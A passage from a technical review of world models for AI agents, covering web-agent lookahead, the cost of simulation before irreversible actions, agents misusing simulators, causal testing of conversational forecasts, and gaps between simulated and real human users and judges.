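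To create training examples, the researchers used a program that matched the elements of a page before and after an action and listed those that had appeared, disappeared or changed. A language model turned the list into a short description of the changes, such as a new price. The researchers collected about 14,000 examples and trained Llama 3.1 8B to predict the description from the user's instruction, the current page and the action.

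At each step, WMA samples several actions and predicts the changes each would cause. A second trained model, the value function, scores each predicted result for progress toward the goal. It learned to do this from recorded tasks, where an action halfway through a successful sequence had a score of 0.5. WMA takes the action whose predicted result scores highest.

The comparison was with the tree-search agent described earlier, which visits the real pages and repeats its steps to get back. Both used GPT-4o as the acting model on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on copies of websites:

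| | WMA | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without lookahead | 12.8% | 15.0% |
| Tasks completed with lookahead | 16.6% | 19.2% |
| Time per task | 140.3 s | 748.3 s |

WMA was 5.3 times as fast as tree search. Tree search's model calls cost 6.8 times as much, but Chae and colleagues attribute this to tree search using images as well as text, so the saving doesn't come from simulation itself. Tree search still completed more tasks, though it also started from a higher baseline.

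The WMA results also show that a bad simulation can be worse than none. On 200 of the tasks, with the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the acting model, the agent completed 22.0% with the trained world model and 18.0% when the value function scored actions without predictions. With a world model trained to write the whole next page, it completed only 14.5%. In terms of the formula, those long predictions took more compute and changed too many choices for the worse.

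A prediction can look accurate and still mislead. In *Beyond State Consistency*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a predicted shop page that gets nearly everything right but omits the product the agent needs. A common measure of word overlap gave such predictions 0.96 out of 1, but only 0.80 to predictions that omitted irrelevant products. The researchers instead rewarded a world model when the next action recorded in the real shop was as likely after the predicted page as after the real one. On simulated shopping tasks, this barely changed the share of pages predicted exactly, from 79.05% to 79.19%. But when Qwen3-8B planned purchases in the simulated shop and the researchers replayed its actions in the real one, it completed 48.3% of the tasks it could complete in the real shop, up from 34.5%. The new training also improved lookahead.

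### Web agents in 2026

Newer agents have surpassed WMA's success rate. *ActionEngine* (2026) reports completing 91.2% of WebArena tasks, with 3.2 times lower delay and 8 times lower cost than Anthropic's agent Claude Code. The system stores each website as a state machine, which records the states the site can be in and how actions lead from one to another. Other recent web agents still use language models as world models. The agent in *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) uses one both to help propose actions and to simulate them.

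Current agents differ widely in cost. On *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a newer benchmark, model fees for runs of 300 tasks came to about $1.29 per task for Claude Code with Opus 5.5 and $0.55 for OpenAI's Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol. *WebChallenger* (2026) describes an agent built on small open models that would cost about $0.03 per task, though on the easier benchmarks used in that paper.

High success rates leave less for lookahead to improve. Suppose an agent costs $1.29 per task and completes 91% of its tasks (the two figures come from different benchmarks). Making seven calls instead of one at every step, all at the same price, would add $7.74 per task. Even perfect lookahead could rescue only the 9% of tasks that would otherwise fail, at about $86 per rescued task. That would be far too much to pay for finding a product page, but it might be worth paying to prevent a mistaken bank transfer. This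 suggests simulating only the few steps where a mistake would be expensive.

### Actions that cannot be undone

Trying an action takes only time and a few model calls if the agent can easily go back, but a bad action that can't be undone does its full damage. If an agent clicks a button to find out what it does and books a non-refundable ticket, it learns what the button does too late to avoid the purchase.

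Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent is about to buy a 300-dollar ticket and has the wrong date in 2% of cases. The expected loss is 6 dollars. A 10-cent simulation that catches half of the mistakes saves 3 dollars on average, minus the cost of any false alarms. An agent that opens the wrong link needs only one more click to recover, so simulating every link could easily be a waste.

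*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based world models, describes two roles that fit this difference. A world model can act as a simulator, which produces possible futures for the agent to choose from, or as a verifier, which screens or rewrites an action the agent has already proposed. A shopping agent could browse without simulation and call a verifier once, before placing the order.

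However, the verifier can be wrong. Chae and colleagues examined 50 of WMA's incorrect predictions and found that 42% included things that wouldn't be on the page, such as products the shop didn't sell. A world model that wrongly predicts a "free cancellation" button would make the ticket look safe. For a large purchase, the agent can also ask its user, who knows the right date. *WebChallenger* recommends human oversight wherever mistakes have serious consequences, because errors build up over many steps.

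Some actions are reversible but slow or expensive. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) argues for world models in robotics, machine-learning engineering and scientific experiments, where agents need many attempts to learn and each attempt takes time or money. *Lookahead-R* (Wu, Guo and Li, 2026) applies the idea to choosing among thousands of online tools, such as weather or flight services. Its world model predicts whether a call to a tool would succeed, how useful the answer would be, and whether it would arrive instantly, quickly, slowly or not in time. A tree search then looks for a good tool within a fixed time budget, counting a failed call as using the entire budget. The search therefore accounts for the time lost to slow or failed calls, although searching also takes time.

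### Agents that ignore or misuse a simulator

If simulation is worthwhile only in some situations, one solution is to let the agent decide when to use it. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Cheng Qian and colleagues tested this with nine models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families, all of which can process images. The models attempted four interactive tasks: crossing a frozen lake without falling in, finding their way through rooms, moving objects with a robot arm, and pushing boxes onto targets.

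For these tasks, the "world model" was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were correct. Each model played without the simulator, with the simulator as an option, and with instructions to simulate before every action. The table shows the average success rates, with the share of episodes in which the model used the optional simulator at least once:

| Model | No simulator | Optional | Required | Used when optional |
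|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 4% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 30% | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 16% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 38% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35% | 27% | 23% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 42% | 38% | 27% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 24% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 24% | 22% |

Only the two GPT-5 models did better on average with the optional simulator, by one or two points. All nine models did worse when they had to use it.

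The researchers also gave the models questions about pictures, with a video generator as the simulator. Five of the nine models used it in fewer than 1% of cases, and GPT-5 never used it. Average accuracy changed by no more than one point. Using the simulator so rarely may be sensible, because the generated images sometimes contained errors and a simulation adds little when a model can already answer the question.

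In their summary, Qian and colleagues report a prediction misuse rate of about 15% and a performance loss of up to 5%. Some losses in the table are larger. Llama 4 Maverick lost 8 percentage points with the optional simulator, and GPT-5-mini lost 25 with the required one.

Qian and colleagues trace the failures to decisions about what to simulate, how to interpret the result, and when to stop and act. In the interactive tasks, models often kept planning without making progress or repeated the same actions. With the pictures, a vague request produced an ambiguous image that confused the model further. When a model simulated only its own first guess, a plausible result could make it more confident in a wrong answer. GPT-4o sorted the cases into these categories, and its main label matched a human's in 82% of the 60 cases the researchers checked.

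Some of the loss probably came from the turn limit. Each episode was limited to 15 turns, and in the published procedure a simulation uses up a turn just as a real action does. When GPT-4o-mini had to simulate, it averaged 12.3 simulations in 14.4 turns per episode, which left about two real actions. Even a model that interpreted every simulation perfectly would struggle to cross several rooms in two moves. The experiment therefore shows that simulation can do more harm than good, but not how much of the harm came from poor judgment and how much from lack of time. On the frozen lake, where the route is short and a single wrong move can end the attempt, GPT-5 succeeded in 77% of episodes without the simulator, 89% when it could choose to simulate and 91% when it had to.

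The researchers suggest simulating several competing guesses and choosing the one that fits best. They also suggest using separate components to decide, check results and keep track of the goal, and training models to use the simulator by rewarding informative requests and penalizing excessive ones.

Training can teach a model to plan selectively. In *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning*, Deng, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a model to decide at each turn whether to make a new plan, continue with the old one or act directly. When it plans, it writes down proposed actions and the situations it predicts will follow. For the training examples, a second model read an existing agent's reasoning and marked where planning had been necessary. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct answers.

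On mathematics, science, data analysis and web research, the larger version used 25.8% to 95.3% fewer reasoning tokens than competitive models of similar size. Those models differ from it in other ways, so selective planning may not explain the whole reduction. During reinforcement learning, plans became 22.8% longer, while the share of turns with planning rose by only 2 percentage points. The model thus learned to look further ahead when it did plan, much like the agents that choose their horizon at each turn. None of these tasks involved another person's reactions, and in a negotiation it might be harder to recognize the turn at which a careless sentence would lose the deal.

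### Planning during a live conversation

The buyer of a television can wait ten seconds before sending a message without the seller noticing, but the same delay before every reply would ruin a phone conversation. Platnick and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab want to avoid writing out possible futures because of this delay. They also argue that world models lose information when they turn a prediction into text.

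MIT Media Lab's *Interaction World Models* gives the example of an agent that supports callers in a crisis. Suggesting a more logical way to see the problem may help a caller who is open to advice, but it may provoke one who is upset and resistant, so before speaking, the agent needs to estimate how each possible reply would affect the caller's trust over the next few turns.

The proposed alternative is Social-JEPA, a small model with 125 million parameters. It turns the conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and predicts the next embedding for each strategy, such as acknowledging the caller's feelings or reframing the problem. To look further ahead, it predicts another embedding from that one, without writing any dialogue. The agent can then compare the strategies, use the best one for its next reply, and plan again after the caller responds.

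Platnick and colleagues compared Social-JEPA with three text-generating models on LID-Bench, a test in which the true values of hidden quantities such as trust are known. Social-JEPA predicted these quantities 2.8 to 3.9 times more accurately and ran its simulations 1,059 to 2,314 times faster. The text-generating models had learned useful information internally, but after five simulated steps, their text omitted 89% to 100% of it.

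Those models were tiny by current standards, with 117 to 350 million parameters, and larger ones may express their predictions much better. DSWM, which has 4 billion parameters and writes text, needs 1.28 seconds per candidate, which is fast enough for typed messages but rather slow for speech. The reported comparison measures forecasts and speed, not whether callers end up calmer. Social-JEPA makes $C$ in the formula very small, but its forecast is useful only if it leads the agent to a better reply.

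## Does a good outcome show that the prediction was right?

Suppose the buyer's agent consults a world model before every message and gets the television for 140 dollars, the lowest price the seller would take. The agent has done well, but the world model may still have been wrong. It may have predicted that a patient seller would counter at 160 dollars, when the seller had to clear the flat and accepted at once.

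It is easy to confuse three claims about such an agent:

- The agent did well, for example by paying a low price.
- The world model read the partner's present state correctly, for example that the seller is in a hurry.
- The world model correctly forecast how the partner would respond to a proposed move, for example that an offer of 120 would bring a counteroffer of 160.

In the sale at 140 dollars, the outcome is good even though the world model misclassifies the seller and predicts the wrong reply. In another sale, the model may correctly classify the seller as hurried but predict that "take it or leave it" will bring a quick yes, when the seller instead takes offense and stops answering. A forecast can also be right when the classification is wrong and the outcome is bad. For example, a world model might predict a counteroffer of 160 after every opening offer of 120, because most sellers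 in its training data replied that way. It misclassifies a hurried seller as patient, but the seller does ask for 160, to hide the hurry, and the buyer pays 160 to someone who would have settled for 140.

Experiments also show that one of the first two claims can be true when the other is false. In *SocialGym*, He, Zhou and Sap (2026) had ten language models play 22 games whose rules decide who wins, and gave the models Elo ratings, as in chess. In one game, Resistance, some players are secretly spies and the others must keep them off their teams. Qwen2.5-3B had a middling rating as a spy (1050), but its rating when it had to find the spies (603) was the lowest of the ten models. A model can evidently do reasonably well in a game of deception even if it is bad at working out who the other players are.

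### Recorded moves and assigned moves

One way to test forecasts is to hide the next reply in a recorded negotiation and have the world model predict it. Jiang and Wang (2026), in *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, explain why this may not settle the third claim. People may concede because they already expect agreement, so a model can learn that concessions come before agreement without learning whether a concession would help bring it about.

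Suppose there are records of 200 sales by phone, and the transcripts look alike up to a certain point. Half of the sellers sounded keen, which the buyers could hear but the transcripts don't show. Keen sellers accept in 80% of cases and cool ones in 20%, whatever the buyer does next:

| Buyer's next move | Keen sellers who accepted | Cool sellers who accepted | All who accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
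| Raised the offer | 64 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 68 of 100 |
| Repeated the offer | 16 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 32 of 100 |

Raising the offer has no effect on the chance of a sale. It seems to double the chance because the buyers mostly raised their offers when the seller sounded keen.

The difference is between two probabilities. $P(Y \mid h, a)$ is the probability of the response $Y$ among cases in which the history was $h$ and the person chose the move $a$. $P(Y \mid h, \mathrm{do}(a))$ is the probability of $Y$ if someone sets the move to $a$, regardless of what the person would have chosen. In the example, the first is 0.68 for raising the offer and 0.32 for repeating it, while the second is 0.50 for both. An agent choosing its next message needs the second. If it relied on the first, it would raise its offer without making the response more likely, and a test on further recordings would still confirm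 its forecast, because buyers in those recordings have the same habit.

We can answer the second question from recordings if the history includes whatever influenced both the move and the response, the move is well defined, and the data contain enough examples of it. These conditions are much easier to meet on a website, where a page responds the same way whatever the reason for the click.

*Cognitive World Model for Progressive BDI/E Trajectory Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained to predict a person's mental state and next message in conversations about topics such as emotional support and donations to charity. The model matched the recorded emotion label in 77.6% of the test cases, compared with 36.4% for GPT-5.5 without this training. But the labels came from a procedure that first summarized the whole conversation,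 including what happened later, and the model had trained on labels of the same kind. The result is evidence that the model can reproduce such labels for recorded conversations, but it doesn't show how the same people would have responded to a different message.

### The audit of 113 works

Jiang and Wang examined how often researchers test a forecast directly. They count a test as direct if, in a single experiment, the system or the experimenter selects the action, a real person responds, and the researchers compare that response with a forecast that takes the action into account. The forecast may use only what the system knows before acting, and the predictor can't have trained on the response.

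They collected 113 works from 1999 to 2026 and could classify the evaluations in 106 of them. They sorted each work by its primary evaluation, meaning the one its abstract and main tables emphasize:

| What the primary evaluation measures | Works |
|---|---|
| Whether the system achieves its objective | 40 |
| What follows actions in recorded data | 32 |
| What another agent thinks or feels now | 25 |
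| How a person responds to an assigned action | 9 |

All nine works in the last row come from tutoring or human-robot interaction, and only two also score a forecast that meets the conditions. Mandel and colleagues (2014) tested predictions of what a learner would do, using data from an educational program that picked its next teaching action at random. Soh and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned people to watch a robot succeed or fail at certain tasks, and predicted how much they would then trust it with other tasks. Of the other seven works, five contain partial evidence, such as a model scored on the data it had learned from, and two measure responses without scoring a forecast.

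Jiang and Wang checked every experiment in the 25 works that use language models, not only the main one in each, and found no direct test. In three of the works, people took part in an interaction or role-play, but none of those experiments scored a forecast of their responses. The 25 include the paper on Foresee and Act, in which GPT-4o was always the partner and people only rated the quality of the written records. The wider sample includes *Deal or No Deal?*, whose program negotiated with people. *Deal or No Deal?* reports the deals the program reached, but no separate score for its predictions of the other side's messages.

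DSWM, which is not in the sample, meets two of the three conditions. Pham and colleagues score its forecasts against replies to assigned actions, which avoids the problem of the keen sellers. However, the replies come from language models.

Language models also produced the draft classifications for the audit. One author, who knew the hypothesis, reviewed every entry. The other author then classified the decisive cases without seeing those answers, and agreed on seven of the nine grades for the assigned-action studies and on 97 of 98 further entries. Resolving the disagreements did not change any classification.

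The sample is a bigger weakness. Jiang and Wang broadened their written inclusion rule after assembling the sample. Their first searches found only one of the nine assigned-action studies and neither of the two direct tests. The others came from a later search aimed at studies of this kind, so more searching might well find more. Two in 113 is therefore not an estimate of how rare direct tests are. The count of zero among the 25 language-model works is more reliable because it covers all of their experiments, but it applies only to those works.

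### A one-turn negotiation experiment

Jiang and Wang also propose a direct test for negotiation but have not yet run it. Each participant negotiates with a system. At one turn, which a fixed rule selects in advance, the system sends one of two complete messages, chosen at random with equal probability. One concedes an item, and the other restates the offer with a justification. Participants learn about both messages when they consent.

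Before the draw, three predictors record how likely the person is to accept on the next turn:

- The history-only predictor sees the conversation but not the message.
- The action-only predictor knows just the average acceptance rate of each message.
- The full predictor sees the conversation and the message, and makes a forecast for each of the two.

All three learn from other participants and stay unchanged during the test. The researchers would score each one with the Brier score, $(\hat{p} - Y)^2$, where $\hat{p}$ is the predicted probability of acceptance and $Y$ is 1 if the person accepts and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. Suppose the history-only predictor gives 0.5, the full predictor gives 0.7 for the concession, and the system sends the concession. If the person accepts, the history-only predictor scores 0.25 and the full predictor scores 0.09, so the full predictor is better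 by 0.16. If the person refuses, the scores are 0.25 and 0.49, so the full predictor is worse by 0.24. The researchers would average these differences over all participants.

The full predictor has to beat both of the others, with the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference above zero each time. Beating the history-only predictor shows that knowing the message helps, but a predictor could do this just by learning that people generally accept concessions more often than justifications. Beating the action-only predictor as well shows that the full predictor also uses information from the particular conversation.

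Some replies will be lost, perhaps more often after one message than after the other. Jiang and Wang would count an observed exit as a refusal, but score a lost reply twice, once as an acceptance and once as a refusal. In the example, a lost reply could contribute anything from −0.24 to 0.16. Using the lowest score for every lost reply, and then the highest, gives the range that must contain the full group's result.

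The experiment is simple enough to run and would fill the gap the audit found, but it covers only two messages and one reply. Each participant receives only one message, so the experiment can't show how that person would have answered the other. An offer accepted on the next turn may also be a bad deal.

Better forecasts also don't guarantee better decisions. In the work by Mandel and colleagues, predictions of unseen learner data improved while the teaching policy chosen with them earned less reward. The earlier pricing examples suggest that this can happen because a forecast that is far off can still rank two offers correctly, while a more accurate one can put two similar offers in the wrong order. Researchers therefore need to measure both forecast accuracy and the results of acting on the forecasts.

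### The agent's next move as a test

Another approach judges a predicted situation by what the agent does with it. Huang and colleagues call a world model functionally consistent if the agent would choose its next action with the same probabilities after the predicted situation as after the real one. They can't observe all of these probabilities in most commercial models, so the reward described earlier checks only one action, the next one in the recording:

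$$R = -\,\big|\,\bar{\ell}(a^{*} \mid h, \hat{s}) - \bar{\ell}(a^{*} \mid h, s)\,\big|$$

Here $a^{*}$ is the recorded action, $\hat{s}$ is the predicted page, $s$ is the real page, and $\bar{\ell}$ is the average log-probability per token that a fixed reference model assigns to the action. The penalty is the same whether the predicted page makes the recorded action too likely or too unlikely.

On this measure, which runs from 0 to 1, pages that omitted irrelevant products scored 0.76, and pages that omitted the product the agent needed scored 0.10. GPT-4o, judging the pages' content, wrongly rated the second group higher, at 0.82 compared with 0.47 for the first.

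The measure also helped correct simulations that were too easy. In TextWorld, a text adventure game, the tiny model Qwen3-0.6B completed none of 200 tasks in the real game but 85 of them in a simulation by an ordinary world model, which made it look fairly capable. When the world model was trained with the new reward, Qwen3-0.6B completed only 19 tasks in the simulation.

Retraining the world model had a much smaller benefit for lookahead. On 200 simulated shopping tasks, Qwen3-8B completed 14.5% without lookahead, 24.0% with the ordinary world model and 25.5% with the retrained one. GPT-4o completed 19.0%, 26.0% and 26.5%, respectively. Most of the improvement came from using lookahead, while retraining added three completed tasks for Qwen3-8B and one for GPT-4o.

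In a negotiation, this test would miss some wrong predictions. If a seller's annoyance doesn't affect what the reference model does, a world model can predict a calm seller instead of an annoyed one and still get a perfect score. The test works only if the reference model responds to the right things.

### From simulated success to real success

A stricter check is to carry out a simulated plan for real. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, let agents complete tasks inside a world model and then replayed the same actions in the real environment. Their consistency ratio divides the success rate of the replayed actions by the agent's success rate when it works in the real environment from the start. A ratio of 1 means that planning in the simulation cost nothing overall. The table shows averages over seven agents, with a trained Qwen2.5-7B as the world model:

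| Environment | Next states predicted exactly | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 79.1% | 0.67 |

Predictions were exact more often in WebShop than in TextWorld, but plans transferred much less well in WebShop. This is partly because TextWorld can describe the same situation in several ways, so many inexact predictions there are harmless. WebShop is also harder to simulate because a search can return almost any products. According to The Decoder's *LLMs could serve as world models for training AI agents, study finds*, the ratio in WebShop rose to nearly 1 when the simulations started from real observations.

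The ratio can overstate the simulation's quality because it compares total successes. In tests by Huang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B had a ratio of 0.83 in WebShop with an ordinary world model. But only 34.5% of the tasks it could complete in the real shop also succeeded when it planned them in the simulation. Successes on tasks it could not complete in the real shop made up most of the difference. Comparing results task by task is therefore safer.

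This check doesn't work for conversations. A buyer can't send a real seller five messages written for a simulated one, since the second message may not make sense after the real seller's first reply. The nearest equivalent is to run the agent with people and compare its results with those in simulation.

### Forecasts of collective belief

Prediction markets provide large-scale data about real people. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price of a contract approximates the probability that traders give to the event. *Building Social World Models with Large Language Models* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses "social world model" for a model that predicts how such a collective belief changes after a piece of news. The paper's data contain about 12,800 daily price changes from more than 3,200 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket. One of the model's two trained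 parts estimates which news item matters, and the other predicts how far that item will move the price.

The researchers trained on data from before November 2025 and tested on later data. The table shows how often three methods predicted the direction of the change correctly:

| Method | Kalshi, all | Kalshi, linked to news | Polymarket, all | Polymarket, linked to news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model, with prices and news | 58.9% | 84.5% | 53.5% | 68.5% |
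| GPT-5.5, with prices and news | 56.4% | 71.1% | 33.7% | 53.4% |
| PatchTST, with prices only | 53.6% | 28.9% | 59.2% | 51.5% |

The figures for changes linked to news are striking, but a forecaster couldn't rely on them because a language model selected those changes after seeing the next day's price. Those changes also make up only about 19% of the cases on Kalshi and 10% on Polymarket. Over all changes, the trained model did slightly better than GPT-5.5 on Kalshi, but on Polymarket it did worse than a method that ignored the news.

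These forecasts are tested against real outcomes, unlike those of most conversational world models. However, the news was not randomly assigned. Yu, Zhao and colleagues assume that, given recent prices, the news arrives independently of whatever else moves the market, and acknowledge that without this assumption their model is predictive and not causal. They also show a case in which the link to the news was spurious. A fall from 0.320 to 0.225 in the probability that the cryptocurrency Ether would reach $6,000 was attributed to an article reporting that Ether was trading flat. A price also combines the views of many traders, so predicting it well is not evidence that a model can predict one seller's reply.

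### How simulated partners differ from people

Most of the conversational experiments described so far used language models as partners, so their results depend on how closely the models resemble people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how the two differ on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer requests for an airline and a shop. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 language models playing the same customers with the same agent.

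The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models as customers, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations. The simulated customers were more polite and gave more information at the start. GPT-4o used polite language in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people. Only 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. Simulated customers also complained less when something went wrong. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. Telling GPT-5-mini to avoid the differences from people that the researchers had found made some of its behavior more human, but lowered its overall realism score from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

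Simulated customers can make a task look harder or easier than it is with real people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran 18 of the shopping tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They had chosen the tasks by how often an agent succeeded with GPT-4o as the customer. On tasks where the agent had failed all five times, it succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded three times in five, it succeeded with only 39.0%. Part of the first difference is to be expected, since five failures in a row can include some bad luck, but luck is unlikely to explain both differences.

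The errors also differed between groups of people. In the United States, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. An agent tuned on simulated customers could therefore work worst for the people the simulation represents least accurately.

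Customer service involves little bargaining, but smaller comparisons suggest that negotiations have the same problem. In a property-style sale in *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), people settled at about $230,000, the middle of the range acceptable to both sides. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini tended towards $225,000, the seller's minimum, whichever side they played. A world model trained on such sellers would predict that real ones give in far more easily than they do. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025) describes a model that offered $350, then answered a $375 counteroffer with an offer below $350. The other model still agreed to a deal, though a person would probably have stopped negotiating.

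Two groups can gain similar totals from bargaining while behaving differently, so the totals alone don't show that language models bargain like people. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) summarizes a comparison in which groups of people and groups of language models gained about as much overall from bargaining games. The language models made cautious proposals that their partners usually accepted, while people conceded less and their partners refused more often.

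### Errors by the judge

Even the first claim, that the agent did well, often rests on another model's ratings. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate the customer-service conversations, it gave the agent much higher ratings for human-likeness, and higher ratings for willingness to use it again, than the people who had talked to the agent did. But its ratings for task completion were slightly lower than theirs. The bias therefore depends on the question, so subtracting a fixed amount from every rating wouldn't remove it.

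Fixed rules can also mislabel outcomes. The benchmark's automatic check compares the final database with the expected one. The human customers considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that the check marked as failures, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those it marked as successes. Some of the customers may have been wrong, since a polite agent can leave someone satisfied without changing the order. But the check also marks a valid solution as a failure if it leads to a different database from the expected one.

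Judges do better where winning is clearly defined. When He and colleagues applied SOTOPIA's rating method to their games, the judge's choice of the better of two players matched the result under the game's rules in 92.5% of comparisons. This is easier than judging an ordinary conversation, because the transcript shows how the game ended. The transcript of a television sale shows the final price, but not whether the seller would have taken less or now regrets the sale.

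Researchers sometimes check a result by changing the judge. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) did this on SOTOPIA with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.1 70B. The scores differed, but all three judges rated the same one of two training methods higher, so the result is less likely to depend on one judge's bias. The judges could still share a bias, for instance toward long and courteous messages, and nobody had compared the two alternative judges with human raters on this benchmark. These limits matter most for agents trained to score well with a judge, such as the one that Wang and colleagues found GPT-4 overrated.
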